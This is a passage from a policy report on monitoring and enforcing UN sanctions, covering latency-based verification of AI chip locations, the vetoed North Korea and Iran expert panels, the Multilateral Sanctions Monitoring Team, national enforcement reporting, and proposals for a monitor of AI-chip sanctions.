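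Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

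Scher and Thiergart explain that the weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it from a chip could have another machine answer from the approved location. They think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. A check reveals only a general area, which makes it more acceptable to data center owners but means it cannot distinguish between two buildings in the same city. A chip disconnected from the internet does not reply, so the rules would have to treat prolonged silence as a reason for an inspection.

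The technology for locating chips is partly ready. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help customers verify where their chips were. This could help an honest owner find stolen equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The industry's public and private positions on it seem to differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not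 respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because the basic method needs only a clock and a protected key, but a determined government might still be able to defeat it.

The bill is also less strict than its name suggests, because it would accept inspections or statements from companies as well as location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism and lets "periodic" audits count as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence. The allegations about dummy servers strongly support this criticism.

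In early December lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

An American law requiring tracking features in chips would not be enough for UN sanctions, because it would not cover Huawei's chips. China has also been suspicious of such features in American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "backdoor". An agreement between the two countries could require both to use the same tracking mechanism and let each examine the other's design. The Security Council could then ban all states from importing large numbers of chips without the mechanism. Customs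 officers could check compliance with a test device instead of judging what a buyer intended.

Neither measure would do much about chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart mention adding a second processor to existing chips to report their location, but this requires the owner's cooperation. The example program's 20,000 chips would have no such device, and the state would have no reason to install one. If the agreement's members had kept a registry from the start, they would at least know which chips were missing. Otherwise they would have to search for the data center.

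## Expert panels, and the vetoes that ended them

Customs officers usually see one shipment at a time. To find the network behind it, someone has to connect a ship in one country with a bank account in another and a front company in a third. The Security Council gave this work to panels of experts, and for almost fifteen years the panel on North Korea produced the fullest public account of how the country evaded sanctions. Russia ended that panel with a veto in 2024, and in September 2026 Russia and China ended a panel on Iran that had been revived but had no members.

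### Who sat on the panels

In June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the UN Security Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint up to seven experts for one year. Paragraph 26 of resolution 1874 required them to gather and analyze information about violations, recommend improvements and report to the Council, all "under the direction of the Committee". *Resolution 1929 (2010)* set up a panel of up to eight for Iran on similar terms. The Council renewed both mandates a year at a time and gave the North Korea panel an eighth seat in 2013.

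The experts were supposed to be independent, but the Secretary-General had to consult the sanctions committee before appointing them, and the most powerful governments expected seats. The seven people who signed the first *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (Birch, Asada and colleagues, 2010) came from the five permanent members, Japan and South Korea. Those seven countries always had an expert on the panel, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024). The first Iran panel was similar. *Letter dated 5 November 2010 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2010) named experts from the five permanent members, Germany, Japan and Nigeria. Ban chose as coordinator Salomé Zourabichvili, a former French diplomat who later became president of Georgia.

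Each expert had a specialty. On the North Korea panel, according to the United Nations, these included nuclear issues, missiles, customs and export controls, finance, and air and sea transport.

### From a tip to a published finding

An investigation often began when a government reported a seizure or passed on intelligence. A state that found banned goods while inspecting Iranian cargo had five working days to tell the committee, according to the UN Security Council's *The 1737 Committee and Its Panel of Experts* (2010). The committee could then write to every country involved. The panel gathered its own information and visited to examine the goods if a government invited it. In October 2010, for example, Nigeria found 13 containers of Iranian weapons in the port of Lagos, and panel members later inspected them there. After investigating, the panel could send the committee a confidential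 incident report with the facts and a suggested response.

The North Korea panel also wrote two regular reports a year. Before naming a person, company or government in a report, the panel gave them a chance to explain themselves. Under UN standards for such reports, which the vetoed 2024 draft resolution (UN Security Council (2024)) cited, experts should rely on authentic documents and first-hand observation where they can, and check claims against other sources.

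The panel's last report, 615 pages long, includes an investigation of the Russian cargo ship *Angara*. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) summarizes the evidence, which built up roughly as follows:

1. Governments told the panel that the *Angara* was known to carry ammunition. They supplied evidence that it had moved hundreds of shipping containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay, in Russia's Far East.
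2. The evidence included a specific delivery, of 300 containers to a Russian naval facility on September 12, 2023.
3. Other material suggested that the cargo was explosive and that trains had taken it to a military supply site not far from the front in Ukraine.
4. The panel set all this out in the annexes to its report of March 7, 2024, without concluding that the containers held weapons.

Nobody outside the two governments had looked inside the containers, so the panel's caution was reasonable. Much of the evidence was already public, because the White House had released satellite images of the same delivery in October 2023. But the panel published it under the UN's name, in a text that its Russian and Chinese members had not blocked, which made it harder to dismiss than an American press release.

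The panel got closer to proof in its final weeks. Three of its members went to Ukraine and examined the remains of a missile that had struck Kharkiv in January. They told the committee that the missile was a North Korean Hwasong-11, but they could not establish who had fired it or from where.

### Who used the reports

Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat, coordinated the North Korea panel from 2021 to 2023. He writes in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that the sanctions committee had not acted on any of the panel's enforcement recommendations since 2017. The panel found in its last report that North Korean tankers had made 87 oil deliveries by late September 2023, which probably brought in two or three times the annual limit. Fifty-five governments called for action, but Russia and China blocked it.

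Companies followed the reports more closely. Banks and insurers used the names, ships and account details in them to decide which customers to turn away. Many governments with no intelligence service watching North Korea also relied on the reports to learn what the sanctions required of them.

Publicity could work even when persuasion had failed. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, described an example to Wit (2024) in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*. Several North Korean banks on the UN list were still using SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The panel tried for a long time to get SWIFT to cut them off, but SWIFT refused. After the panel described the case in its 2017 report and the press covered it, SWIFT ended the service.

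Western governments disliked that finding, and the United States also disliked the same expert's section on the trouble aid groups had getting exemptions. Kleine-Ahlbrandt says the United States had held up exemptions to retaliate for Russian and Chinese delays in listing new names, and that the process became much faster after publication. These cases are good evidence that the panel was willing to criticize the governments that supported it most.

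### What the experts could not do

The panel could not force anyone to answer its questions. Resolution 1874 only "urges" states to cooperate and supply information. Penton-Voak says that during those two years no sanctions evader, and no state that helped one, replied constructively. The panel also worked with obsolete computer systems, and most of its members were diplomats and former officials rather than trained investigators.

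The experts could publish a finding only if they all agreed, so the Chinese and Russian members could keep an investigation out of a report or weaken its conclusions. NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* reports that Penton-Voak had to give up the post after a dispute over the coordinator's role. In 2021 the Chinese expert added several dissenting footnotes to a report, which Green and colleagues call highly unusual. This was arguably a better way to disagree than blocking a finding, because readers could see both the finding and the objection.

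The panel needed the consent of the Council's members to publish a report. It completed its first report in May 2010, but China delayed publication until November. China also blocked publication of the 2011 report, which described missile technology passing between North Korea and Iran, though the press soon obtained a copy.

In 2018 the United States blocked the release of an amended version of the panel's midterm report. Russia had pressed the panel to amend the report, and the new version left out some references to Russians accused of violations, according to The Moscow Times' *US accuses Russia of covering up breaches of NKorea sanctions*. Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018) lists protecting the panel from pressure by Council members among the issues facing the Council.

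Governments applied pressure partly through appointments. Kleine-Ahlbrandt says the United States tried to appoint someone to the panel who had represented it on the sanctions committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who reported directly to its Foreign Ministry, and other countries followed. Experts on loan from their governments were easier to influence because they would need those governments for their next jobs.

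As trust declined, the panel received less information. It often began with intelligence that governments had edited to hide its source, and then tried to confirm it independently. Penton-Voak says that governments became less willing to share their best material once they saw Russian and Chinese experts blocking its use. The panel then had less evidence for its reports, which made it easier to call them weak.

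### The veto of March 2024

The Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years. Russia voted for renewal in March 2022, a month after invading Ukraine, and again in March 2023. However, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) notes that Russia tried to narrow the panel's work in 2023.

In March 2024 the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for another year. Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let Russia end them all with a single veto. The United States refused but agreed, with Japan and South Korea, to keep the panel's midterm report confidential, hoping China would then restrain Russia. The Council postponed the vote from March 22 to allow more talks, but in *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), Security Council Report expected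 members to vote on the same text. On March 28, 13 members voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. The panel stopped work on April 30.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records Russia's reasons for its veto. Its ambassador argued that the sanctions were "detached from reality", had not achieved their aims, burdened ordinary North Koreans and had no end date. He also said the panel served the West by printing biased information and studying newspaper headlines and poor photographs. China agreed that sanctions should not last indefinitely.

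Opponents of the veto accused Russia of hiding its own purchases of North Korean arms. In the *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, five governments described the veto as an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and Russia. South Korea's ambassador compared it to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

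Some of Russia's complaints had merit. The panel did depend heavily on Western information, as Penton-Voak concedes, but its experts had repeatedly asked Russia and China for information and received none. Russia was also right to complain that the sanctions had no end date, but it could have pursued that complaint while leaving the panel in place.

The timing supports the Western explanation. Russia had accepted the panel's supposed bias for years, then vetoed its renewal three weeks after the *Angara* findings came out. In August 2023, Russia had also vetoed an extension of the sanctions on Mali after the experts there reported on the Russian paramilitary group Wagner. Green and colleagues also report that many diplomats came to believe Russia had intended the veto from the start. Embarrassment was probably not the only motive, since Russia was also campaigning against Western sanctions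 in general.

### An Iran panel with no members

The panel's mandate returned with the old resolutions on Iran in September 2025, but the Council had to appoint the panel's experts by consensus. Russia and China did not accept that the resolutions were back in force, so the panel had no members for a year.

On September 17, 2026, nine days before the mandate was due to expire, the United States asked the Council to extend it. Eleven members voted in favor, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Russia also objected to holding the meeting, arguing that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when resolution 2231 expired.

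Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the United States accused Russia and China of stifling reports about their own activities. The United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel and focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions list. Russia and China can obstruct both steps in the committee too.

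The veto made little practical difference because Russia and China had already kept the panel from working by not agreeing to any candidates. The design of a monitoring body has to protect its appointments as well as its mandate.

### Eleven governments outside the UN

After the 2024 veto, governments considered several ways to replace the North Korea panel. The sanctions committee's chair could have collected evidence alone, but Russia or China could have blocked the chair from even inviting a speaker. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which has created bodies to investigate abuses in Syria. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would vote for a similar body on North Korea, and a narrow result would have damaged the body's standing. CSIS suggested that an enlarged G7 take over much of the coordination.

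The governments chose something close to that. In October 2024 the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) joined Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea in forming the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). It has published three reports so far:

| Date | Subject | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Military cooperation between North Korea and Russia | North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles |
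| October 2025 | Cybercrime and IT workers | North Korean hackers stole at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025 |
| September 2026 | Workers abroad | North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million from them in 2025 and kept 80 to 90 percent of their wages |

The first report stated outright what the UN panel could only suggest about the *Angara*. No Russian expert had to approve it, and the members could draw on their own intelligence.

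The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also uses public sources and acknowledges that it cannot independently verify every media report it cites. Before publishing the 2026 report, it notified 35 countries, nearly all of those it planned to name. It printed their replies when these contained new, substantive information, and it offered to publicize the efforts of countries that investigated or sent workers home. The notice and printed replies serve the same purpose as the panel's right of reply, and the offer of publicity adds an incentive to cooperate.

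The usual objection is that the team has no UN mandate. Aaron Arnold, a former member of the UN panel, predicted in RUSI's *Former UN Expert Group* (2024) that this would hurt its credibility in many countries. Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (2026) reports that North Korea called the team a "ghost group" and its inquiries unlawful interference. North Korea's legal charge is weak, because governments don't need UN permission to publish what they know, but the objection about credibility is stronger. Kleine-Ahlbrandt argued that no outside body could match the panel's authority or impartiality, while Penton-Voak thought that such a body would earn a reputation fairly quickly if its reports were accurate.

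Penton-Voak, the former coordinator, wanted a different kind of body, however, made up of professional investigators of any nationality who would be under contract to be impartial and to stay out of cases involving their own countries. The MSMT consists of governments, all of them American allies or close partners, so it would be unlikely to publish findings like the UN panel's on SWIFT or American delays to aid.

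This may not matter much to banks. Arnold said in RUSI's *US calls for China to help monitor sanctions on North Korea* (2024) that banks would use an outside body's reports regardless of its political standing. A bank mainly wants to know whether an account is risky, and it already follows American lists. But a government in Africa or Southeast Asia that doesn't want to offend China has an easier excuse to ignore the MSMT than it had to ignore the panel.

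### Trade since the panel closed

The best-known attempt to measure North Korea's trade since 2024 is a June 2026 study by the Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights and the British research group Data Desk. The two groups counted large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports totals of 783 in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. At Nampo, the main coal port, the count rose from 554 to more than 3,000. Ships on the sanctions list made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019.

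These figures suggest that shipping has grown a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that coal exports have grown. The count includes every large cargo ship, whatever it carried, and a ship that waits in port for weeks can appear in several images. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025. According to the study, that is a bare minimum, since it would fill fewer than 40 ships of 39,000 tons each. But one government gave the UN panel an estimate of 3.7 million tons for just the first eight months of 2019. The estimates come from different governments and may not be comparable, but they don't show that coal exports have passed their 2019 level.

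Even a clear increase would not prove that closing the panel caused it. North Korea shut its border in 2020 and reopened it gradually from 2023, so trade would have recovered anyway. Russia began buying North Korean arms in 2023, while the panel was still at work, and the oil limit had gone unenforced for years. The MSMT's figures on North Korean workers in China are mixed. From 2023 to 2025, 10,000 to 20,000 went home, and about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026.

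The panel's reports probably made evasion more expensive by exposing ships and front companies, but did not stop it. Since the panel closed, outsiders have had less information to judge how evasion has changed.

### What a monitor for AI sanctions would need

An AI monitor would need a wider range of skills than the eight-member nuclear panels had. Besides experts on customs and finance, it would need people who could identify a chip from a photograph of a circuit board, read training code, and estimate what a data center contains from its power supply and cooling equipment. Those estimates only set an upper limit on the number of AI chips, because a building with enough power for the example program's chips could instead hold ordinary web servers or machines that mine cryptocurrency. Most people with the right experience work for a few companies that pay far more than the UN does. If the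 monitor borrowed engineers from these companies, it would need to keep those from Nvidia, for example, off cases that involved Nvidia or its rivals.

Company records would be more useful than photographs for tracking AI chips. Manufacturers know their chips' serial numbers and first buyers, and repair requests can reveal where the chips went later. If a resolution merely urged cooperation, companies could refuse, as SWIFT did. The Security Council could instead require every government to make companies on its territory answer the monitor's requests within, for example, ten days.

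The monitor would also have to test the hardware to catch dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case, but testing a sample would be enough. Suppose a data center's owner has replaced 250 of its 2,500 servers with dummies. A server picked at random has a 90 percent chance of being real, so the chance that 22 in a row are real is about 0.9²², or 10 percent. An inspector who tests 22 random servers therefore has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

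If the owner has replaced only 25 servers, inspectors need about 220 tests for the same chance. But a smuggler who wanted 2,500 servers would have to take 25 from each of 100 such data centers. With just 22 tests per site, inspectors would have about a 20 percent chance of finding a dummy at each one, and would almost certainly find some across all 100. The method works only in countries that let inspectors in, and the inspectors, not the owner, have to choose which servers to test.

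Companies would worry about how the monitor handled their information. A competitor could learn from Nvidia's sales records who was building large data centers and when, and China would have the same concern about Huawei's. The UN panel's record on secrecy was not reassuring, since one of its 2023 reports leaked before it reached the Council. The monitor could reduce the risk by leaving the records with the companies and asking only about particular serial numbers. An AI agreement could also borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a detailed annex on confidentiality and allows inspectors to let a factory cover equipment unrelated to their questions.

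The monitor's mandate should not depend on yearly votes. In December 1999 the Council set up UNMOVIC, the weapons inspectorate for Iraq, without an expiry date and paid for it from Iraq's oil revenue. Closing it took another resolution, in June 2007, so no single state could end it. But UNMOVIC outlived its purpose, because its inspectors had left Iraq before the American invasion of March 2003 and never returned.

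An AI resolution would also have to protect the monitor's staff and reports. It could let the Secretary-General make appointments alone if the committee had not agreed within 30 days. Reports could become public automatically after a fixed period, with any dissent recorded in footnotes. Every permanent member would have to accept these terms at the start. They might do so while they all wanted the sanctions, but Russia and China have seen how useful the existing rules are to a state under investigation.

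### Three kinds of monitor compared

The possible models are a UN panel, the technical body that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create, and a coalition team like the MSMT.

| | UN panel | Treaty's technical body | Coalition team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Council resolution | Consent of the treaty's members | Agreement among a few governments |
| Access to chips and records | By request, unless the resolution makes answers compulsory | Inspections and a chip registry in member states | Its members' own records and intelligence |
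| Who could obstruct it | Any permanent member, at renewal | The United States or China, through the Executive Council | Only its own members |
| Main weakness | Little independence from the Council | No right to enter non-member states | Limited trust outside the coalition |

The treaty's technical body would be the best place to start. It would have permanent staff and current records, and would know when chips disappeared from a member's data center. It could not enter the state running the example program, but neither could a UN panel without an invitation.

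A coalition team could then investigate where the chips had gone. If it included both the United States and China, its findings would be much harder to dismiss than the MSMT's, because the two countries rarely have the same reasons to accuse anyone. Such a team would also cover both Nvidia's and Huawei's sales. A UN panel would give the findings more weight with the other countries the chips had passed through, but Russia, France or the United Kingdom could veto its creation or any renewal it needed.

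Any of the three would have to work faster than the North Korea panel did. The *Angara* delivered its 300 containers 177 days before the panel's report came out, and in that time the example program could repeat GPT-4's training almost six times. Penton-Voak recommended that a new monitor publish incident reports as violations happened, in addition to regular reports. For AI, the incident reports would matter most, and the monitor would sometimes have to publish them before it could prove what the chips were doing.

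## What states report about their own enforcement

Inspections and asset freezes work only where national law makes a banned sale a crime and gives officials the power to stop it. The Security Council therefore asks governments to report what they have done to enforce its sanctions. *The Value of Reporting* (Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans, 2023) found that nearly a third of UN members had not sent a single report on North Korea by October 2022.

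### From a resolution to a customs officer

The ban on supplying North Korea with listed weapons goods, in resolution 1718, reaches a customs officer in Hong Kong in four steps:

1. The Council orders every state to prevent supplies "through their territories or by their nationals", or on their ships and aircraft, in the words that a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper reproduces.
2. China's Foreign Ministry instructs the Hong Kong government to carry out the resolution, because China is the UN member.
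3. Hong Kong's chief executive issues a regulation under a local law, the United Nations Sanctions Ordinance. The regulation makes it a crime for anyone in Hong Kong, or for a Hong Kong company abroad, to supply the goods, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison.
4. Officers can then question a ship's captain, search the cargo and hold the ship while they investigate.

If a government never takes the third step, an officer who finds listed steel in a container may have no legal grounds to keep it.

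Resolution 1718 on North Korea gave states 30 days to report on how they were enforcing it. Resolution 1737 on Iran gave them 60 days, and resolution 2270 on North Korea gave them 90. According to Security Council Report, the resolutions of 2016 and 2017 called for "concrete measures" and for further reports whenever the committee requested them. The North Korea committee's reporting template covers the laws, procedures and policies behind each measure, and how states responded to any violations.

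Few legislatures can pass a law in 30 days. The United States already had most of the laws it needed, but the date on the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 13 November 2006* (2006) is still the day of the deadline.

Atwood and colleagues write that states that never report fail to meet a legal obligation. The obligation is clear in resolution 1737, in which the Council "decides" that states must report, but less clear in resolution 1718, which only "calls upon" them to do so.

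### How many reported, and how late

By January 10, 2007, almost two months after the deadline in resolution 1718 on North Korea, 46 countries and the European Union had reported on their enforcement, according to the UN Security Council's *5618th meeting* (2007). The response on Iran was similar, with reports from 58 states and the European Union by about five weeks after the deadline, according to Iran Watch's *Progress Implementing Resolution 1737 (2006)* (2007).

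The table shows how slowly later reports arrived. The Iran figures come from the UN Security Council (2010, 2013). The North Korea figures come from Security Council Report and the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018).

| Target | Resolution | Deadline | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1737 (December 2006) | 60 days | 92 (end of 2010) | 96 (end of 2012) |
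| | 1747 (March 2007) | 60 days | 79 | 85 |
| | 1803 (March 2008) | 60 days | 68 | 79 |
| | 1929 (June 2010) | 60 days | 45 | 80 |
| North Korea | 2270 (March 2016) | 90 days | 110 (August 2018) | 111 (end of 2018) |
| | 2321 (November 2016) | 90 days | 101 | 102 |
| | 2371 (August 2017) | 90 days | 82 | 84 |
| | 2375 (September 2017) | 90 days | 81 | 83 |
| | 2397 (December 2017) | 90 days | 60 | 66 |

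Reminders from the North Korea committee had little effect. During 2018 it sent 358 letters and other messages to 132 states and other recipients, and held five regional meetings to explain the sanctions. Yet a year after the Council adopted resolution 2397, its harshest on North Korea, about two-thirds of UN members had not reported on how they were enforcing it.

Atwood and colleagues examined the 670 reports on North Korea that states had submitted by October 2022 and compared the regions:

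| Region | States that had reported at least once | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 43 of 43 | 44% |
| Asia | 39 of 46 | 31% |
| Americas | 20 of 35 | 13% |
| Africa | 24 of 54 | 8% |
| Oceania | 4 of 14 | 3% |

The states that mattered most to North Korea's trade reported much more often than average. The country's seven nearest neighbors reported on all eight resolutions that asked for reports. Nine countries handle about two-thirds of the traffic through the world's largest ports, and eight of them also reported on all eight resolutions. The ninth, the United Arab Emirates, reported on five.

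### What the reports contain

Many reports state only that a country has taken "all measures required", or that it has passed the resolution on to the relevant ministries. Of the 58 states that had reported on resolution 1737 by March 2007, 51 replied that they already had suitable laws. Those replies may well have been true, but the Council could not tell from them whether anyone was applying the laws. The American delegate complained that some reports contained far less detail than others.

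Resolution 2397 also required separate reports on sending North Korean workers home. The panel of experts had received only 37 midterm reports by August 2019, and Takeuchi notes that several gave no figures for how many workers were in the reporting country or had left.

Atwood and colleagues counted reports without scoring their quality, so their figures measure participation better than enforcement. The *Peddling Peril Index*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, comes closer to measuring enforcement. It scores 200 countries and territories on their treaty commitments, trade-control laws, monitoring of trade, financial controls and enforcement. But its researchers rely mainly on public information, so a government that publicizes its prosecutions may score better than one that enforces its laws without publicity.

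### Lack of staff, fatigue and indifference

Poorer and less stable states are less likely to report. Only 10 of 27 low-income countries had reported on their enforcement of the North Korea sanctions, compared with 52 of 59 high-income ones. Of the 50 most stable states in the Fragile States Index, which rates countries' risk of collapse, 48 had reported, compared with 22 of the 49 least stable.

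Officials also describe practical problems. A 2020 survey went to national contact points in 105 states for resolution 1540, the Council's general rule against weapons proliferation to private groups. Many respondents had trouble with reporting or were unsure of their role, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Only 34 contact points replied, and the busiest offices may have been the least likely to answer.

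Lack of staff doesn't fully explain why some states haven't reported on North Korea. In Africa, 53 of 54 states have reported at least once on the UN's voluntary program against illegal small arms, more than twice as many as have reported on North Korea. Of the 185 states that have reported to the 1540 Committee (2025), at least 55 had sent nothing on North Korea by October 2022. These governments can report to the UN, at least when they have enough time or help, or care about the subject. Small arms kill people in many African countries, whereas a government with no North Korean trade may see little point in describing how it would stop such trade.

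Reporting fatigue probably adds to the problem. In less than two years, the Council adopted five resolutions on North Korea that asked for new reports. Governments often saved effort by combining their answers, and 154 of the 670 reports covered more than one resolution. Atwood and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of eight reporting systems for conventional arms, which found that participation in many of them had fallen. This evidence suggests that asking for more reports would produce less detailed ones, though it doesn't prove that fatigue caused any particular state's silence.

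### Vague wording

Takeuchi argues that unclear resolutions make enforcement harder even for governments that want to comply. The best evidence is the 2016 ban on buying North Korean "rare earth minerals". China applied it to a single customs code. The European Union applied it to a different set of ores, and Russia's list included metals, compounds and the alloy in lighter flints. All three have large customs services, so a lack of staff does not explain the differences.

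The sanctions committee sometimes declined to clarify a ban. It left each state to define the "luxury goods" that nobody may sell to North Korea. At the January 2007 Council meeting, France complained that the committee had not even confirmed that toothpaste, which contains traces of embargoed fluoride, was legal.

Resolution 2397 limits refined oil in barrels, but states report their deliveries in tons. They reported 29,044 tons for the first half of 2019. This would be about 218,000 barrels if it was all diesel and 247,000 if it was all gasoline, by the Qatar Petroleum conversion rates that Takeuchi cites. The difference is 6 percent of the yearly limit, enough to delay a warning that the limit is near. But it is small compared with that year's undeclared tanker deliveries, which far exceeded the whole limit even if the tankers were only a third full.

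More exact wording can help. Resolution 2397 bans North Korea's exports of "food and agricultural products" but lists only three chapters of the customs code. China's recorded imports under those chapters fell from $105 million in 2017 to $10 million in 2018. Its imports of flour and other milled products, which the resolution left out, rose by only about $400,000. The gap that worried Takeuchi existed, but North Korea had earned very little through it by then. These figures cover only declared trade, so some banned produce may still have crossed the border unrecorded.

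Takeuchi wants oil suppliers to report in barrels, and wants the Council to make better use of customs codes, define banned activities more clearly and tell states exactly what to report. Reporting in barrels is easy, but the other changes are harder because the governments that agreed on the vague wording also sit on the committee that would have to interpret it.

### Unwillingness, and why a filed report proves little

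Some states use vague wording in resolutions to avoid their duties. In January 2020, 28 states circulated a letter arguing that North Koreans earning money abroad had to go home whatever visa they held. Russia, which employed many of them, replied that the letter misread the resolution. Russia also told the panel that a company founded solely by a North Korean citizen was an ordinary Russian firm, so the ban on joint ventures did not apply to it. Both readings favored Russian employers and North Korean business, which suggests that clearer guidance alone would not have changed Russia's behavior.

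States can also choose not to report violations. According to Fox News' *No country reports Iran arms embargo violation, UN experts say*, the Iran panel noted in 2015 that no government had reported a new violation during the nuclear talks. The panel suggested that Iran might have been buying less, or that governments might have kept quiet to protect the talks. But governments hadn't reported any travel-ban violations either, even though newspapers had covered the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani's trips to countries he was barred from entering, and the panel had published photographs of him there.

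China has reported on every North Korea resolution, often in detail. A RAND Corporation study of the panel's findings from 2010 to 2021, cited by Atwood and colleagues, found far more evasion activity in China than in any other Asian country. Eritrea also reported on all eight resolutions, yet in 2016 another government intercepted North Korean military radio equipment on its way there.

Zambia, by contrast, had sent no report by October 2022, even though its central bank had ordered monthly checks for North Korean accounts in 2017 and its parliament had passed a nonproliferation law in 2018. A report shows only that a government has staff who answer UN requests, so evidence of enforcement has to come from other sources, such as court records, seizures or another country's trade figures.

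### Which governments would have to report on AI chips

A UN ban on supplying AI chips to an outlier state would need a law in every country, because a front company can register anywhere. It would not need a report from every country. About 15 governments oversee most of the supply chain and many of the places where chips end up:

| Stage | Main locations |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | United States, China |
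| Making processors and memory | Taiwan, South Korea, China, United States |
| Making the most advanced chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Packaging chips and assembling servers | Taiwan, South Korea, China, Malaysia, Mexico, United States |
| Reexporting them | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong |
| Hosting them in large numbers | United States, China, Japan, India, United Kingdom, France, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

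Hosting is more concentrated than the last row suggests. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 percent.

A system of 193 national reports would include every small island state but leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the chips and is not a UN member. The smaller group could include Taiwan through a separate arrangement, and the group's reports would be easier to check against one another. Suppose the United States records 100,000 AI chips exported to Malaysia in a year, and Malaysia reports 78,000 in its data centers and 2,000 sent on to Thailand, which confirms their arrival. Investigators would then have 20,000 missing chips to look for, as many as the example program has. The North Korea reports rarely allow this kind of comparison because so many contain no figures.

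Smugglers would respond by moving to countries outside the group, so the Council could require a report from any state that imports more than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents in a year. The Council could identify most such states from exporters' figures even if they filed no report.

The greater risk is that the United States or China would leave something out of its reports. If Huawei sold a data center directly to the outlier state and neither government reported it, no third country's records would show the sale. Reports from the other 191 UN members would not fix that, just as other members' reports did not stop Russia from supplying oil to North Korea.

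A useful AI report could fit on two pages, with serial numbers in a confidential annex. Every 90 days, each government in the group would give:

- the law that bans the supply, the agency that enforces it, and any prosecutions
- the number of AI chips made, imported, exported and scrapped, by model and by country of origin or destination
- the location, owner and chip count of each large data center, and the date of its last inspection
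- the number of shipments opened and servers tested, and how many failed the check
- refused licenses, seizures and missing chips, with the buyer's name and the next known destination

Governments should have to enter a zero where they have nothing to declare, because a blank could mean either that an agency found no smuggling or that it never looked. An entry of "0 servers tested" would make clear that it never looked.

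## Expiry dates and the snapback of sanctions on Iran

The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so governments must enforce them until the Council votes to end them. In resolution 2231 of July 2015, the Council instead set dates on which the remaining restrictions on Iran would end, and it added the snapback in case Iran broke the nuclear agreement.

### Why the Council set dates

Restrictions on arms and missiles were among the last issues that negotiators settled in Vienna. Iran wanted them to end along with the nuclear sanctions, and Russia supported Iran on arms. The United States wanted to keep both. They compromised by giving the restrictions end dates, counted from the agreement's "adoption day", October 18, 2015.

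| Date | What ended, or was due to end |
|---|---|
| January 16, 2016 | The earlier sanctions resolutions |
| October 18, 2020 | Restrictions on selling heavy weapons to Iran and on buying arms from it |
| October 18, 2023 | Restrictions on missile-related trade, and the remaining asset freezes |
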